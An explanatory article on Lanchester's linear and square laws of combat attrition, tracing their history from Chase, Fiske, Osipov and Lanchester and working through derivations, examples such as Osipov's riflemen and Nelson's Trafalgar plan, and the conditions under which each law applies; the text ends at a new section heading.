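# Lanchester's linear and square laws and the trade-off between numbers and quality

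## The question the equations answer and who wrote them

Lanchester's laws are two mathematical rules for how opposing forces wear each other down in a fight and which side has anyone left at the end. Frederick William Lanchester, an English car and aircraft engineer, published them in 1914. They are mainly used to work out when a larger force of weaker units beats a smaller force of stronger ones.

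Under the square law, doubling a force's numbers helps it as much as making each of its units four times as effective. Under the linear law, it helps only as much as making each unit twice as effective. For a force of 100 to fight 300 on even terms, each of the 100 must therefore be nine times as effective as each of the 300 under the square law, but only three times as effective under the linear law. At odds of ten to one, the smaller force's units must be 100 times as effective under the square law and 10 times under the linear law. Roughly, the square law applies when everyone can shoot at anyone, and the linear law applies when the fight consists of separate duels or of fire into an area where nobody can pick out a target.

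The question of how much numbers matter relative to quality has come up again with artificial intelligence. An AI system is software, so whoever controls it can run as many copies as the available computers can support. The question matters whether those copies face human forces or fewer, stronger AI systems.

### Units, losses and rates

Two forces, Red and Green, have R and G units. A unit is a member of a force, such as a soldier, an aircraft or a drone, that fights and is lost as a whole. The choice of unit depends on the fight. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) counted men on land, batteries in an artillery duel, capital ships at sea and machines in the air. Attrition is the loss of units during a fight, so R and G shrink as the fight goes on.

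Each side also has a unit effectiveness, written r for Red and g for Green. This is the rate at which one of its units puts enemy units out of action under aimed fire, in which each shooter picks a target and moves to the next once it is down. If r is 0.05 per minute, one Red unit takes twenty minutes on average to put one Green unit out of action, and twenty Red units together average one a minute. Both rates depend on the target as well as the shooter, so g falls if Red gets better armour.

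A worked example shows how the losses build up. Osipov (1915), in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, set 1,000 riflemen against 800 who were just as good. In each interval of time every rifleman puts 0.04 of a man out of action, or one man every 25 intervals. The first three intervals go like this:

| Interval | Larger side at the start | Its losses | Smaller side at the start | Its losses |
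|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 800 | 40 |
| 2 | 968 | 30 | 760 | 39 |
| 3 | 938 | 29 | 721 | 38 |

The larger side's losses in each interval depend on the number of its enemies (0.04 times 800 is 32 in the first), not on its own size. But its own size determines how fast those enemies disappear, and so how much fire it takes later. The exchange ratio, which is the larger side's losses divided by the smaller side's, falls from 0.80 (32 to 40) in the first interval to 0.76 (29 to 38) in the third. Neither side shoots any better, but the larger side faces fewer rifles, so its lead keeps growing.

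The table is slightly inaccurate because it treats men who fall early in an interval as if they kept shooting until it ended. Osipov cut the intervals to a quarter of their length, with a quarter of the hits in each, and found that the results barely changed. As the intervals get shorter, the results approach fixed values. After five of the original intervals, the step-by-step method leaves 856 men against 612, while the exact answer is 859 against 615.

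The symbol dR/dt stands for what this shrinking of the intervals arrives at: the rate at which R is changing at one instant. The letter d marks a very small change, so dR/dt is a very small change in R divided by the very small time in which it happens. It works like the reading on a speedometer, which gives a speed at a moment and not a distance travelled. A minus sign means that the force is getting smaller, and if dR/dt is −32 with time in minutes, Red is at that moment losing units at a rate of 32 a minute. For two forces under each other's aimed fire the rates are

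dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

In words, Red loses units at a rate equal to the number of Green units times the effectiveness of each, and Green's losses follow the same rule with the sides swapped. If Red is Osipov's larger side, dR/dt starts at −0.04 × 800, a loss of 32 men per interval, as in the first row. The square law follows from this pair of equations, and the linear law from a different pair.

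### Four authors in thirteen years

People hoped for a science of war long before these equations appeared. Tolstoy considered the idea in *War and Peace*, where he proposed multiplying an army's mass by its "spirit" to get its force. He reasoned that if ten men destroy fifteen and lose only four of their own, then four of the first side equal fifteen of the second, and the ratio of spirit between them is 15 to 4. Numbers and quality count equally in this rule, as they do in the linear law.

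The earliest known version of the square law comes from Jehu Valentine Chase, a lieutenant in the US Navy, who wrote a short staff paper on sea fights in 1902. Fowler (1995) goes through its algebra in *De Physica Belli*, a long survey of attrition theory. Chase gave every ship a stock of "life", the damage it could absorb, and a rate of "destruction", the damage it could deal. A ship's fire weakened in proportion to the damage it had taken, so ships lost strength gradually instead of dropping out all at once. Two fleets are evenly matched when life, times destruction, times the square of the number of ships is the same for both. Only the number of ships is squared, and quality is already the product of two parts, hitting power and staying power. By Chase's formula, ten ships that fight eight identical ones to the finish take half as much damage as they deal. The Navy kept the paper classified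 until 1972, which limited its influence to people with access to it. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School later traced it from a footnote in a book by another American officer, Bradley Fiske.

Fiske was the first of the four in print. The U.S. Naval Institute lists "American Naval Policy", by Commander Bradley A. Fiske, as its prize essay for 1905. The essay contained the main ideas of a discrete version of the equations, which advances in steps as Osipov's table does. Fiske divided a battle into equal periods and in each period subtracted from each fleet a fixed fraction of the other's strength. The fraction is a tenth in the examples Fowler describes from Fiske's later book, which expands the essay. Fiske described the process in words and numbers and never wrote a differential equation. Weiss (1962), in *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, put the essay at least ten years ahead of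 Lanchester, but that figure counts from Lanchester's 1916 book, and the law had appeared earlier.

According to the notes of Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated Osipov into English, Lanchester drafted the work in the winter of 1913–14 and published it as a series in the British journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. The square law appeared in the issue of 2 October 1914. (Fowler dates the chapter to 21 October, but the chapter itself is dated the 2nd.) The book followed in London in January 1916, the year in which many accounts place the law. Lanchester deliberately kept the original dates at the head of the chapters, with a sour remark about "the ever ready plagiarist". Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, calls the law the best-remembered result of Lanchester's excursion into military theory. The book is about aircraft, and Lanchester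 introduced the chapter as a digression on the advantage of concentration, that is, of bringing more of one's own units to bear at once on part of the enemy's force.

Osipov's work appeared in five parts in *Voenniy Sbornik* (Military Collection), a Russian journal, from June to October 1915. For decades hardly anyone outside Russia knew of it. A Soviet book on military forecasting claimed in 1975 that Osipov had found the equations before Lanchester, but it gave no reference, and Fowler at first took this for another patriotic invention. Rehm later found the articles through the Library of Congress. In September 1988 two Soviet authors, Yusupov and Ivanov, repeated the claim in a journal of military history and asked for the name "Osipov-Lanchester equations". They put Osipov a year ahead by comparing his 1915 articles with Lanchester's 1916 book, but Lanchester had already published the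 equations on 2 October 1914, about eight months before Osipov.

Osipov could have seen *Engineering* in those eight months, but Helmbold and Rehm think he knew nothing of Lanchester or Fiske. They point out that his preface describes the subject as one that military writers had apparently not dealt with, that he cites no earlier work on it, and that the scope and originality of the articles suggest long thought. His silence about predecessors is weak evidence, since someone who had borrowed the ideas would also have kept quiet. The contents of the articles are stronger evidence. Osipov reached his solution through a series like Newton's binomial expansion, a method the translators have found in no other author. He was also the first to publish explicit formulas for how many units each side has left at any moment. He calculated that one cannon is worth about a hundred riflemen, and he compared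 the theory with 38 battles. The work fills 55 pages, and eight months in the middle of a war would have been a short time to read Lanchester and go so far beyond him.

We know almost nothing about M. Osipov himself. His translators, Helmbold and Rehm, could not find his first name, age or profession, or whether he survived the war and the revolution. He denied having any practical military experience, yet he knew the Russian field regulations and the usual spacing of troops in an assault. He took his mathematical tables from an engineer's handbook. His first article appeared while the German army was breaking through the Russian front at Gorlice-Tarnów, and he complained of the pressure of events and hoped to return to the subject in peacetime. Helmbold and Rehm wonder whether he was a young scholar turned officer, writing in haste before he left for the front. Jacob Kipp, a specialist on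 the Soviet army, searched at length but found only one Osipov of the period with an interest in applied science and mathematics. That Osipov directed a technological institute in Kharkov, but his first name was Ivan, which does not match the initial M.

Fowler thinks it matters little who was first and credits Lanchester as the founder, since Chase's paper lay hidden, Fiske supplied no mathematical formalism and Osipov was apparently known only in Russia. Several people arrived at the same rule starting from naval gunnery, air fighting and infantry battles, which matters more than the order of publication. Their agreement shows how easily the square law follows from the assumption that losses depend on the number of enemies shooting, but it is not evidence that real battles satisfy that assumption.

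### Lanchester's reply to the sceptics

Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and many merits and faults of the weapons are unknown, and that luck plays a part, so it is "ridiculous to pretend to calculate anything". He answered that everybody already calculates. Military authorities compare the numbers on each side before any war, and newspapers do it endlessly. Anyone who counts forces accepts that mathematics applies to them, though only in a special case. He compared someone who trusts the count but rejects any further mathematics to someone who trusts a weighing machine but refuses to correct for arms known to be of unequal length.

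Lanchester wrote that training and morale can no more enter an equation than one can judge the quality of wine or steel by its weight. Weapons can, because one can measure how fast and how accurately a rifle or a machine gun fires. Major-General Sir David Henderson, the head of British military aeronautics, made a similar point in his preface to the book. He thought that war has too many accidents for exact science to govern it, but that there are some rules no commander may lightly break, and he valued the square law for putting one of them into figures.

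The reply is a good answer to people who count divisions but dismiss formulas, since a bare count is also a formula, and a cruder one. But it doesn't establish that squaring the numbers is the right correction. The owner of a faulty scale can find the correction by measuring its arms, whereas Lanchester deduced his from assumptions about how men shoot and supported it with examples, such as Trafalgar, that he picked because they illustrated the point.

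Osipov answered the same objection differently. He agreed that morale, tactics, armament and terrain change the losses in any single battle, but he expected them to favour different sides in different battles, so that over many battles they would largely cancel and leave the effect of numbers visible. This works only if neither the larger nor the smaller army tends to have the better troops or ground. His approach at least made it possible to settle the dispute with casualty lists.

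## Aimed fire and the square law

The square law rests on a change in how soldiers defend themselves. A swordsman can parry a blow with his sword or shield, which keeps one opponent busy, but a rifleman's only defence, as Lanchester put it, is to put the other man out of action first. A general who doubles his swordsmen gets hardly any more of them into the fighting at a given moment, because the extra men stand behind the line. If the men have rifles, they can all fire at once, and at the same few enemies.

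The equations take this to its limit. Every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Shooters lose no time in switching targets, even when few enemies are left. Unit effectiveness stays the same from the first shot to the last. No reinforcements arrive and nobody withdraws. The forces are also large enough for their numbers to fall smoothly instead of by whole units. Osipov stated the central assumption in terms of ammunition: the number of enemies that a rank of riflemen hits depends on how many rounds it fires and not on how many enemies stand in front of it. Under these assumptions the loss rates are the familiar pair for aimed fire:

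dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

### From loss rates to a winner

To find the winner there is no need to follow the fight minute by minute. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves a relation between the two sides' losses, dG/dR = rR/gG, or

gG dG = rR dR.

In any short stretch of the fight, then, Green's loss multiplied by gG equals Red's loss multiplied by rR. Adding up all these small losses, which is what integration does, turns R dR into half of R² and G dG into half of G². The result is that

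rR² − gG² = constant.

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, check directly that the difference between rR² and gG² never changes. As Red shrinks, rR² falls at the rate 2rR × gG. As Green shrinks, gG² falls at the rate 2gG × rR, which is the same. Lanchester proved the result for equally good units by drawing two squares whose side lengths represent the sizes of the forces. At every instant, the larger square loses a long, thin strip along its edges and the smaller square loses a short, wide strip of the same area.

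MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Whichever side starts with more keeps the same lead throughout, so only the other side can fall to zero. The size of the lead gives the number of survivors. If Red wins, Green's term is zero at the end and Red has

√(R₀² − (g/r)G₀²)

units left, where R₀ and G₀ are the numbers at the start. For Osipov's 1,000 riflemen against 800 equally good ones, the difference of the squares is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. Its square root is 600, so the larger side loses 400 men in destroying 800. The difference is already visible partway through. After five intervals 859 men face 615, and 859² − 615² is again 360,000, apart from a small rounding error.

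The same formula gives the number at which Red breaks even, G₀√(g/r). With fewer units than this Red loses, and with more it wins.

The argument also works without calculus. If the fight advances in steps, as in Osipov's table, MacKay shows that each step multiplies the difference between the fighting strengths by 1 − rg. With r and g both at 0.04, the difference shrinks by only 0.16 per cent per step, and this shrinkage disappears as the steps get shorter. The difference keeps the same sign as long as both sides have units left, so the same side wins as in the continuous version.

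### How the fight runs over time

The constant identifies the side that cannot lose, but it does not show that the fight ever ends. For that one needs the numbers at each moment. If k stands for √(rg), they are

R(t) = R₀ cosh(kt) − √(g/r) G₀ sinh(kt)

G(t) = G₀ cosh(kt) − √(r/g) R₀ sinh(kt).

The hyperbolic cosine and sine are cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 and sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, where e is about 2.718. For Osipov's riflemen k is 0.04, so after five intervals kt is 0.2. At that value cosh is 1.0201 and sinh is 0.2013, so the larger side has 1,000 × 1.0201 − 800 × 0.2013 = 859 men, the figure quoted above.

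Osipov noticed from these formulas that when the two sides are equally good, the total number of men shrinks by a fixed percentage in each interval and the gap between the sides grows at the same rate. In his example, the total falls from 1,800 to 1,474 over five intervals while the gap widens from 200 to 244. He multiplied the total by the gap to get the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers, and this product stays constant because the two rates match. This was a second proof of the square law. It also shows why the fight must end, because the growing gap eventually equals the shrinking total, and at that point the smaller side has nobody left.

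If Red is the stronger side, Green reaches zero at time

T = (1/2k) ln[(√r R₀ + √g G₀) / (√r R₀ − √g G₀)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to 1,000 riflemen facing various numbers of equally good opponents at Osipov's rate of fire.

| Opponents | Survivors of the 1,000 | Length of the fight, in intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 866 | 14 |
| 800 | 600 | 27 |
| 900 | 436 | 37 |
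| 990 | 141 | 66 |
| 1,000 | none | no end |

A force of 1,000 that kills all 900 of its equally effective opponents still has 436 men left. If both sides' effectiveness doubles, the fight takes half as long, but the winner and the number of survivors stay the same.

When the two sides are exactly matched, both shrink by the same percentage in each interval and neither ever reaches zero, so *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) describes an endless conflict in which both groups are destroyed and neither wins. At Osipov's rate, half of each side would remain after 17 intervals and a quarter after 35. Lanchester pointed out that a real force cannot follow this curve forever, because it consists of whole men and the curve must stop at the last one. He also called the balance unstable. If one side ends up with a few more men by luck, the gap starts to grow as it does in any other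 fight.

### Why numbers count twice

Suppose Red has 100 units and gets 100 more. Its fire doubles, so Green loses units twice as fast. Green's fire is no heavier than before and is now spread over twice as many targets, so each Red unit is half as likely to be knocked out in the next minute and on average fights for twice as long. With twice as many units each firing for twice as long, Red fires four times as many shots. The original 100 could do as much damage only if each were four times as effective, because better shooting doesn't spread the enemy's fire.

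Lanchester applied the same reasoning to a machine-gunner who does the work of sixteen riflemen. If 250 machine-gunners replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, each draws four times as much fire as a rifleman would have. He therefore lasts a quarter as long and does the work of only four riflemen before he is hit.

### Fighting a divided enemy

Lanchester was mainly interested in concentration, and his first case was two armies of 1,000 equally good men. If both fight at full strength, neither has an advantage. But suppose one army, Blue, fights the other's two halves one after the other. Blue's 1,000 men destroy the first 500 and have 866 left, who then destroy the second 500 and have 707 left. Blue has destroyed an army of its own size and lost 293 men. It loses more men to the second half (159) than to the first (134) because it is smaller by then.

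A larger army can lose its advantage in the same way. In a single battle, 1,400 men beat 1,000 and have about 980 left. If the 1,000 can instead fight them as two forces of 700, one at a time, they destroy the first and have about 714 men left to face the second, a slight advantage that Lanchester rounded to a draw.

In Lanchester's best-known example, an army of 50,000 can fight 40,000 and then 30,000 to a standstill, because 50,000² equals 40,000² plus 30,000². The order doesn't matter, since the army has 30,000 men left if it beats the 40,000 first and 40,000 left if it beats the 30,000 first. If the two smaller armies join up before the battle, their 70,000 men have nearly twice the fighting strength of the 50,000 (49 to 25) and beat them with about 49,000 survivors. Lanchester drew all such cases as right-angled triangles, with the forces that fight one after another as the two short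 sides and the single force that matches them as the long side.

The triangle shows how many more battleships a navy needs if it divides its fleet. If 60 battleships together are enough to meet an enemy, two equal fleets stationed too far apart to help each other need about 85 in total, or roughly 40 per cent more. Lanchester thought that even this figure understated the disadvantage of dividing the fleet, since the enemy might beat one fleet, go home for repairs and come back for the other. The crews of the first fleet would also know that they were outnumbered and "already beaten on paper".

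The general rule is short. If Green meets Red in N equal parts, one after another, each part has R/N units and a fighting strength of r(R/N)². The N parts together come to

rR²/N.

Splitting Red into two equal groups therefore halves its fighting strength, and splitting it into ten leaves a tenth. MacKay's example shows how this can reverse a result. Red has twice as many units as Green, say 200 against 100, but each Green unit is three times as effective. Taking r as 1 and g as 3, Red's strength is 200² = 40,000 and Green's is 3 × 100² = 30,000, so Red wins with 100 units left. If Green can instead fight Red in two groups of 100, one after the other, Red's total strength is only 2 × 100² = 20,000. Green wins, with 82 units left after the first fight and 58 after the second. If Red were split into four equal groups, Green would finish with 82.

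MacKay concludes that a side with the advantage in numbers should bring all its units into action as quickly as it can. A smaller but better force should try to prevent a general mêlée and pick off its opponents. He mentions Hannibal, who surrounded a larger Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC. The Romans in the middle of the crush could not reach an enemy.

Dividing a force hurts it only when the two sides divide in different proportions. If the 200 Reds and the 100 Greens both split in half and fight two simultaneous battles, Red wins each with 50 units left, for the same total of 100 as before. MacKay compares this to Galileo's argument about falling cannonballs: an imaginary line drawn through a battle cannot change its outcome, so a real division that leaves the same odds in each part cannot change it either.

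In the extreme case, Green meets the Reds one at a time. N then equals R, and Red's fighting strength rR²/N becomes rR, which is proportional to Red's numbers rather than their square, because a Red unit that fights alone has no comrades to share the fire. Green still fights as a single force and keeps its strength of gG². In MacKay's example, Red's strength drops from 40,000 to 200, and Green loses about a third of one unit in destroying all 200 Reds. The formula understates Green's losses here because it treats a lone unit as fading away gradually, whereas a real soldier shoots at his full rate until he is hit and so does twice the damage. Correcting for this raises Green's losses to about two-thirds of a unit, but Red's strength is still proportional to its numbers.

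Lanchester reached much the same result by imagining reinforcements that arrive in ever smaller detachments. He concluded that their fighting value falls to nothing, however many there are in total. He restricted this to open ground. The law does not cover a small force that is hidden or dug in, because the enemy cannot all aim at it at once.

Osipov considered a milder form of the same mistake, in which a commander sends his men into a single battle in instalments. Two armies have 3,000 riflemen each. One sends them all in at the start, while the other sends 1,000 at the start, 1,000 after two intervals and 1,000 after four. When the battle stops after six intervals, the first army has lost 396 men and the second 682. If both had sent everyone in at the start, each would have lost 640. Holding men back therefore raised the second army's losses by only 42 but reduced its enemy's by 244.

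### Nelson's plan and other ways to split a force

Lanchester's main historical illustration was the plan that Nelson wrote on 9 October 1805, twelve days before Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against a French and Spanish line of 46. If the two whole fleets had fought each other, the larger would have won with about 23 ships left, according to the square law. Nelson proposed instead to cut the enemy line in half and attack the rear 23 ships with 32 of his own. His other 8 would hold off the front 23, which would need hours to turn round and help.

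By the square law the 32 beat the 23 and have about 22 left. The 8 are all lost, but they reduce their opponents from 23 to just under 22. The survivors on each side then fight at nearly equal strength, and the British win with five or six ships left. To beat both halves of a divided enemy in turn, a force has to be √2 times as large as each half, which for halves of 23 means 32.5 ships. Nelson's 32 is so close that Lanchester thought Nelson must have had an equivalent rule for planning his tactics, though he allowed that experience could have led to the same plan. The agreement is weak evidence for the law, because it is only one number in one plan, and any admiral who wanted a comfortable margin over the rear while sparing a few ships for the front would have chosen a number near it. In the battle itself 27 British ships fought 33, in two columns instead of three, and a very light wind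 helped to keep the enemy's front ships out of the action.

Slavík and Švígler solve a general version of Nelson's problem of how many ships to send where. Red has a fixed number of units to divide among several battlefields. It knows how many Greens are on each, and nobody can move between battlefields once the fighting starts. In a losing fight, each extra unit does more damage than the one before. Against 100 equally good Greens, 50 Reds destroy only 13 before they die, but 100 Reds destroy all 100. So to inflict the greatest total loss, Red should send either nobody or exactly the break-even number to each battlefield, with at most one battlefield getting whatever is left over.

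Concentrating a force can destroy more of the enemy than dividing it, even when the concentrated force loses its battle. Suppose that 95 Reds face two separate groups of Greens, one of 100 and one of 20, and that all units are equally good. If Red sends 20 units against the small group and 75 against the large one, it wipes out the small group and destroys 54 Greens in all. If it sends all 95 against the large group, it destroys 69. Red loses every unit in both cases.

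Slavík and Švígler prove that choosing among many battlefields is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow. They also give an exact method for whole numbers of units. The number of steps grows with the number of units times the square of the number of battlefields. For 10,000 units and 50 battlefields, this takes about 25 million steps, which is few for a computer, so the difficulty is mostly theoretical at this scale.

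The best way to divide a force among battlefields depends on the commander's aim. A commander who wants to win on as many battlefields as possible should start with those that have the lowest break-even numbers. One who must win on all of them with the fewest losses should spread the force in proportion to the break-even numbers.

### Stopping before annihilation

Real forces seldom fight to the last man; they retreat or surrender first. The rule about annihilation is still useful because the same comparison of fighting strengths also determines which side is first to lose a tenth, a fifth or any other fraction of its units.

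To see this, write x for the fraction of Red's original force that is still fighting and y for the fraction of Green's. Since rR² − gG² keeps its starting value, the fighting strength that Red has lost always equals the fighting strength that Green has lost:

rR₀²(1 − x²) = gG₀²(1 − y²).

If rR₀² is the larger of the two starting strengths, 1 − x² is smaller than 1 − y², so x is larger than y. This means that from the first shot onwards, the stronger side has kept a larger fraction of its force. If both sides give up after losing the same fraction, the weaker side gives up first, whatever the fraction is.

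Osipov assumed that a side gives up after losing 20 per cent of its men, since the losing armies in his 38 battles had lost about a fifth of theirs in killed and wounded. In his example of 1,000 men against 800, the smaller side gives up when it is down to 640. The larger side then has 877 left, a loss of 12 per cent. If it had started with 2,000 men, it would have lost 58 instead of 123, so putting more men into a battle can reduce a side's losses in number as well as in percentage.

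The winner gets a less favourable exchange ratio if the battle stops early. When 1,000 riflemen fight 800 to the finish, the larger side loses 400 men and the smaller side 800, a ratio of 0.50. If the battle stops when the smaller side has lost 20 per cent of its men, the losses are 123 and 160, a ratio of 0.77, only slightly better than the initial 0.80. The larger side's advantage grows as the enemy's fire weakens, and a short battle leaves little time for that.

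Concentrating forces still helps in short battles. In Osipov's example, 3,000 riflemen fight three separate forces of 1,000 in turn, each of which gives up after losing 200 men. The 3,000 lose 205 men and inflict 600 losses. If the two full armies had fought until each was down by a fifth, each would have lost 600. Unlike in a fight to the finish, 2,400 of the beaten men survive and can reunite.

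When one side is more willing to retreat than the other, the more determined side can defeat a much larger force. Suppose that Red retreats after losing 10 per cent of its units and Green only after losing 30 per cent. With 0.9 and 0.7 in the equation above, Red needs about 2.7 times Green's fighting strength to make Green retreat first. If the units are equally good, Red needs 64 per cent more of them than Green.

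It is also doubtful that armies have a fixed breaking point. Osipov's translators note that analysts still often assume one, although the assumption is "well known to be inadmissible". One of the translators, Helmbold, had examined it years earlier in *Decision in Battle* (1971), where he worked out what should follow if a force gives up at a certain fraction of casualties, either fixed or varying by chance. He did so because several models that the US Air Force used to evaluate weapons included such a breaking point.

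## Duels, area fire and the linear law

The linear law can apply when units cannot all pick out and fire at each other. Fighting strength is then effectiveness times numbers. The law has two derivations, one for duels along a line and one for fire into an area. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls the two results the first and second linear laws.

### Fighting in pairs

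Suppose the ground has room for P pairs of fighters. Each Red man in the line puts down the man facing him at the rate r, and each Green man does the same at the rate g. When someone falls, the next man behind him steps forward, and the rest wait. As long as both sides can fill the line, the loss rates are

dR/dt = −gP and dG/dt = −rP.

Neither R nor G appears on the right, so each side loses men at a constant rate however many it has. Lanchester described this kind of fight only in words. *Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022), a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the constant loss rates that his description implies.

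The same steps as for the square law remove both time and the width of the line, and give

rR − gG = constant.

The side with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers wins. If Red wins, it has R₀ − (g/r)G₀ men left. The exchange ratio stays constant throughout the battle, whereas in Osipov's table of riflemen it kept improving for the larger side.

The width of the line affects only how long the fight takes. Suppose 1,000 men meet 500 of equal quality, and each man in the line puts 0.04 opponents out of action per interval. If there is room for 50 pairs, each side loses two men per interval, and the smaller force is down to 100 men after 200 intervals. With room for 100 pairs, this takes 100 intervals. Each side loses 400 men in both cases. Once the smaller side can no longer fill the line, fewer pairs fight. This slows both sides' losses equally and leaves the constant unchanged,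 as long as the larger side's spare men still wait their turn.

Lanchester used this kind of fight to show that concentrating forces had once been worth much less. Suppose a Blue army of 1,000 attacks half of an equally good Red army of 1,000. Blue loses 500 men destroying the first 500 Reds, then meets the other 500 on equal terms. It would have done just as well against all 1,000 at once. With rifles, the same manoeuvre leaves Blue with 707 men after destroying both halves of the Red army.

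James Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, worked out what it costs to destroy 100 equally good enemies with forces of different sizes:

| Size of the winning force | Its losses in duels | Its losses under aimed fire |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 38 |
| 200 | 100 | 27 |
| 300 | 100 | 17 |
| 500 | 100 | 10 |

In duels the extra men help to decide who wins, but they don't save anybody on their own side.

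Lanchester wrote that he was contrasting the old and new conditions as extremes, and he didn't think that ancient battles were exactly like this. Before an army broke, the pressure of a crowd counted for something apart from the men's blows, and once it fled, the victor could use all his numbers in the pursuit. Bows and crossbows let many men shoot at a few, within limits. He added in a footnote that the last few men of a beaten force would each face several attackers. This correction is small. Even if the last 20 of the 500 Reds killed nobody, Blue would have 520 men left instead of 500. Pursuit could matter far more, because it begins while much of the beaten army is still alive.

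### Firing into an area

Lanchester's other case is long-range fire at a ridge or a position that the enemy is known to hold. The shots land at random, so the number of hits depends on how thickly the men are spread. He calculated this for an aeroplane machine-gunning a line of infantry from low altitude. If one man lies on every 100 square feet of ground and presents a target of about 5 square feet, one bullet in twenty hits somebody. With one man on every 200 square feet, it would be one bullet in forty.

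The same reasoning gives the loss rates for two forces that fire at each other in this way. Red is spread over an area A and Green over an area B. In each unit of time, the fire of one Red unit covers an area p, in which it puts any Green unit out of action, and the fire of one Green unit covers an area q in the same sense. Taylor breaks this area down into the rate of fire, the target's exposed surface and the chance that a hit disables it. All the Green units together cover qG, and there are R/A Red units on each piece of ground of unit size, so

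dR/dt = −(q/A)GR and dG/dt = −(p/B)RG.

Losses now depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters. Both equations contain the product of R and G, which cancels when one is divided by the other, and the result is again a weighted difference of plain numbers:

(p/B)R − (q/A)G = constant.

A force's fighting strength is therefore proportional to its numbers and effectiveness and, as MacKay points out, inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy is spread. Multiplying the expression by both areas gives pAR − qBG, which is also constant and is easier to interpret. Red's numbers are now multiplied by Red's area, so spreading out over twice the area is worth as much to Red as having twice as many units.

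The quantities p/B and q/A are losses per shooter, per target and per unit of time, so they cannot be compared with effectiveness under aimed fire, which is measured only per shooter and per unit of time. Caldwell and colleagues call such a comparison one of apples with oranges.

Under area fire, numbers count only once because extra units are also extra targets. If Red puts 200 units where it had 100, it fires twice as many shots. But each Green shot now falls among twice as many units and hits twice as many, so the risk to each Red unit is the same as before. Under aimed fire, that risk would have halved.

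Whether Blue gains by attacking the two Red groups of 500 in turn depends on how much ground each group occupies. Lanchester assumed that a force occupies the same area however many men it has. If each group of 500 spreads out as widely as the whole 1,000 would have, Blue loses 500 men to the first group and faces the second on equal terms, as in the duels. If each group keeps to half the ground, Blue's shots fall among men as densely packed as before, while only half as many enemies shoot back. Blue then loses 250 men to each group and has 500 left. Concentration helps Blue in this case, though less than under aimed fire.

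The two kinds of linear-law fight also run differently over time. Duels go on at a steady pace until one side can't fill the line, but area fire becomes less and less effective as targets thin out, because the gunners keep shelling ground where nobody is left. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, give the exact solution. Let u be the fraction of Green that Red's fire destroys per unit of time at the start, and v the fraction of Red that Green's fire destroys. If u and v differ, then

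R(t) = R₀(u − v) / (u − v exp(−(u − v)t))

G(t) = G₀(u − v) / (u exp((u − v)t) − v),

where exp(x) means eˣ. If u is larger than v, Green's numbers approach zero but never reach it. Suppose 1,000 Reds face 500 Greens, with u at 0.04 and v at 0.02, so that each side loses 20 men in the first interval. After 100 intervals Green has 36 men left, and after 200 it has about 5. Two equal forces of 1,000 that start by losing 40 men per interval are down to half after 25 intervals and to a quarter after 75, compared with 17 and 35 under aimed fire.

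### What decides which law applies

Weapon range does not appear in the derivation of either law, although many accounts assign the linear law to ancient armies with swords and the square law to modern ones with guns. Range usually matters because it lets surplus units join the fight and makes the next target quicker to reach. Giant Battling Robots (2010), a blog about war games, gives the example of a platoon of dwarves armed with battle-axes. They fight under the linear law on foot and under the square law on motorcycles, which let them reach any new target at once without extending the range of their axes.

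Which law applies therefore depends on whether surplus units can engage, and whether finding the next target takes longer when few remain. Suppose that a shooter needs one minute to hit a target he has found, and 100/R minutes to find one when R are left. With 1,000 targets, the search takes six seconds, so he puts one out of action every 1.1 minutes. With only 10 left, the search takes ten minutes and each success takes 11. Early in the fight, the loss rate depends almost entirely on the number of shooters, as under the square law. By the end, it is nearly proportional to the number of targets as well, as under the linear law. This change happens even though the shooters use aimed fire throughout, and the range need not change.

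Area fire can also produce the square law. If the survivors move closer together as others fall, keeping the same spacing, each shot remains as likely to hit someone as it was at the start, so losses depend only on the number of shooters. Taylor collects these conditions from earlier work by Brackney and Weiss, and the table also includes duels.

| Kind of fight | As one side's numbers fall | Law |
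|---|---|---|
| Duels along a line | Waiting men fill the gaps | Linear |
| Aimed fire | The next target is as quick to find as before | Square |
| Aimed fire, with most of the time spent searching | Search time rises in inverse proportion to the targets left | Linear |
| Area fire | The survivors stay spread over the same ground | Linear |
| Area fire | The survivors close up and keep the same spacing | Square |

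Lanchester gave an example in which moving closer brings the square law into force. A Blue force of 100 machine-gunners faces 1,200 Red riflemen, and each machine gun does the work of sixteen rifles. At long range both sides can only fire at an area, so Red loses sixteen men for every gunner and would lose all 1,200 in hitting 75 gunners. But if the riflemen advance until everyone can pick out individual targets, they can lose half their men on the way and still win. Their fighting strength is then 600² = 360,000, against 16 × 100² = 160,000 for the gunners, and they end the fight with about 447 men. Lanchester called this an unexpected deduction, since it means that men facing a very deadly weapon may have to get closer to it whatever their losses. His figures assume that all 100 gunners survive until the riflemen arrive and that no more than 800 riflemen fall on the way, because 400 is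 their break-even number.

Lanchester expected the square law to hold better at sea than on land. Naval gunners always aim at a particular ship, and at the battle ranges of 1914, about four to five miles, he thought almost any number of ships could fire at one. He thought the same would be true of aircraft, which can also attack from above and below. Land battles are harder to classify. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) repeats the analyst Willard's point that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, which do not all follow the same law.

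### Changing the law by choice of ground

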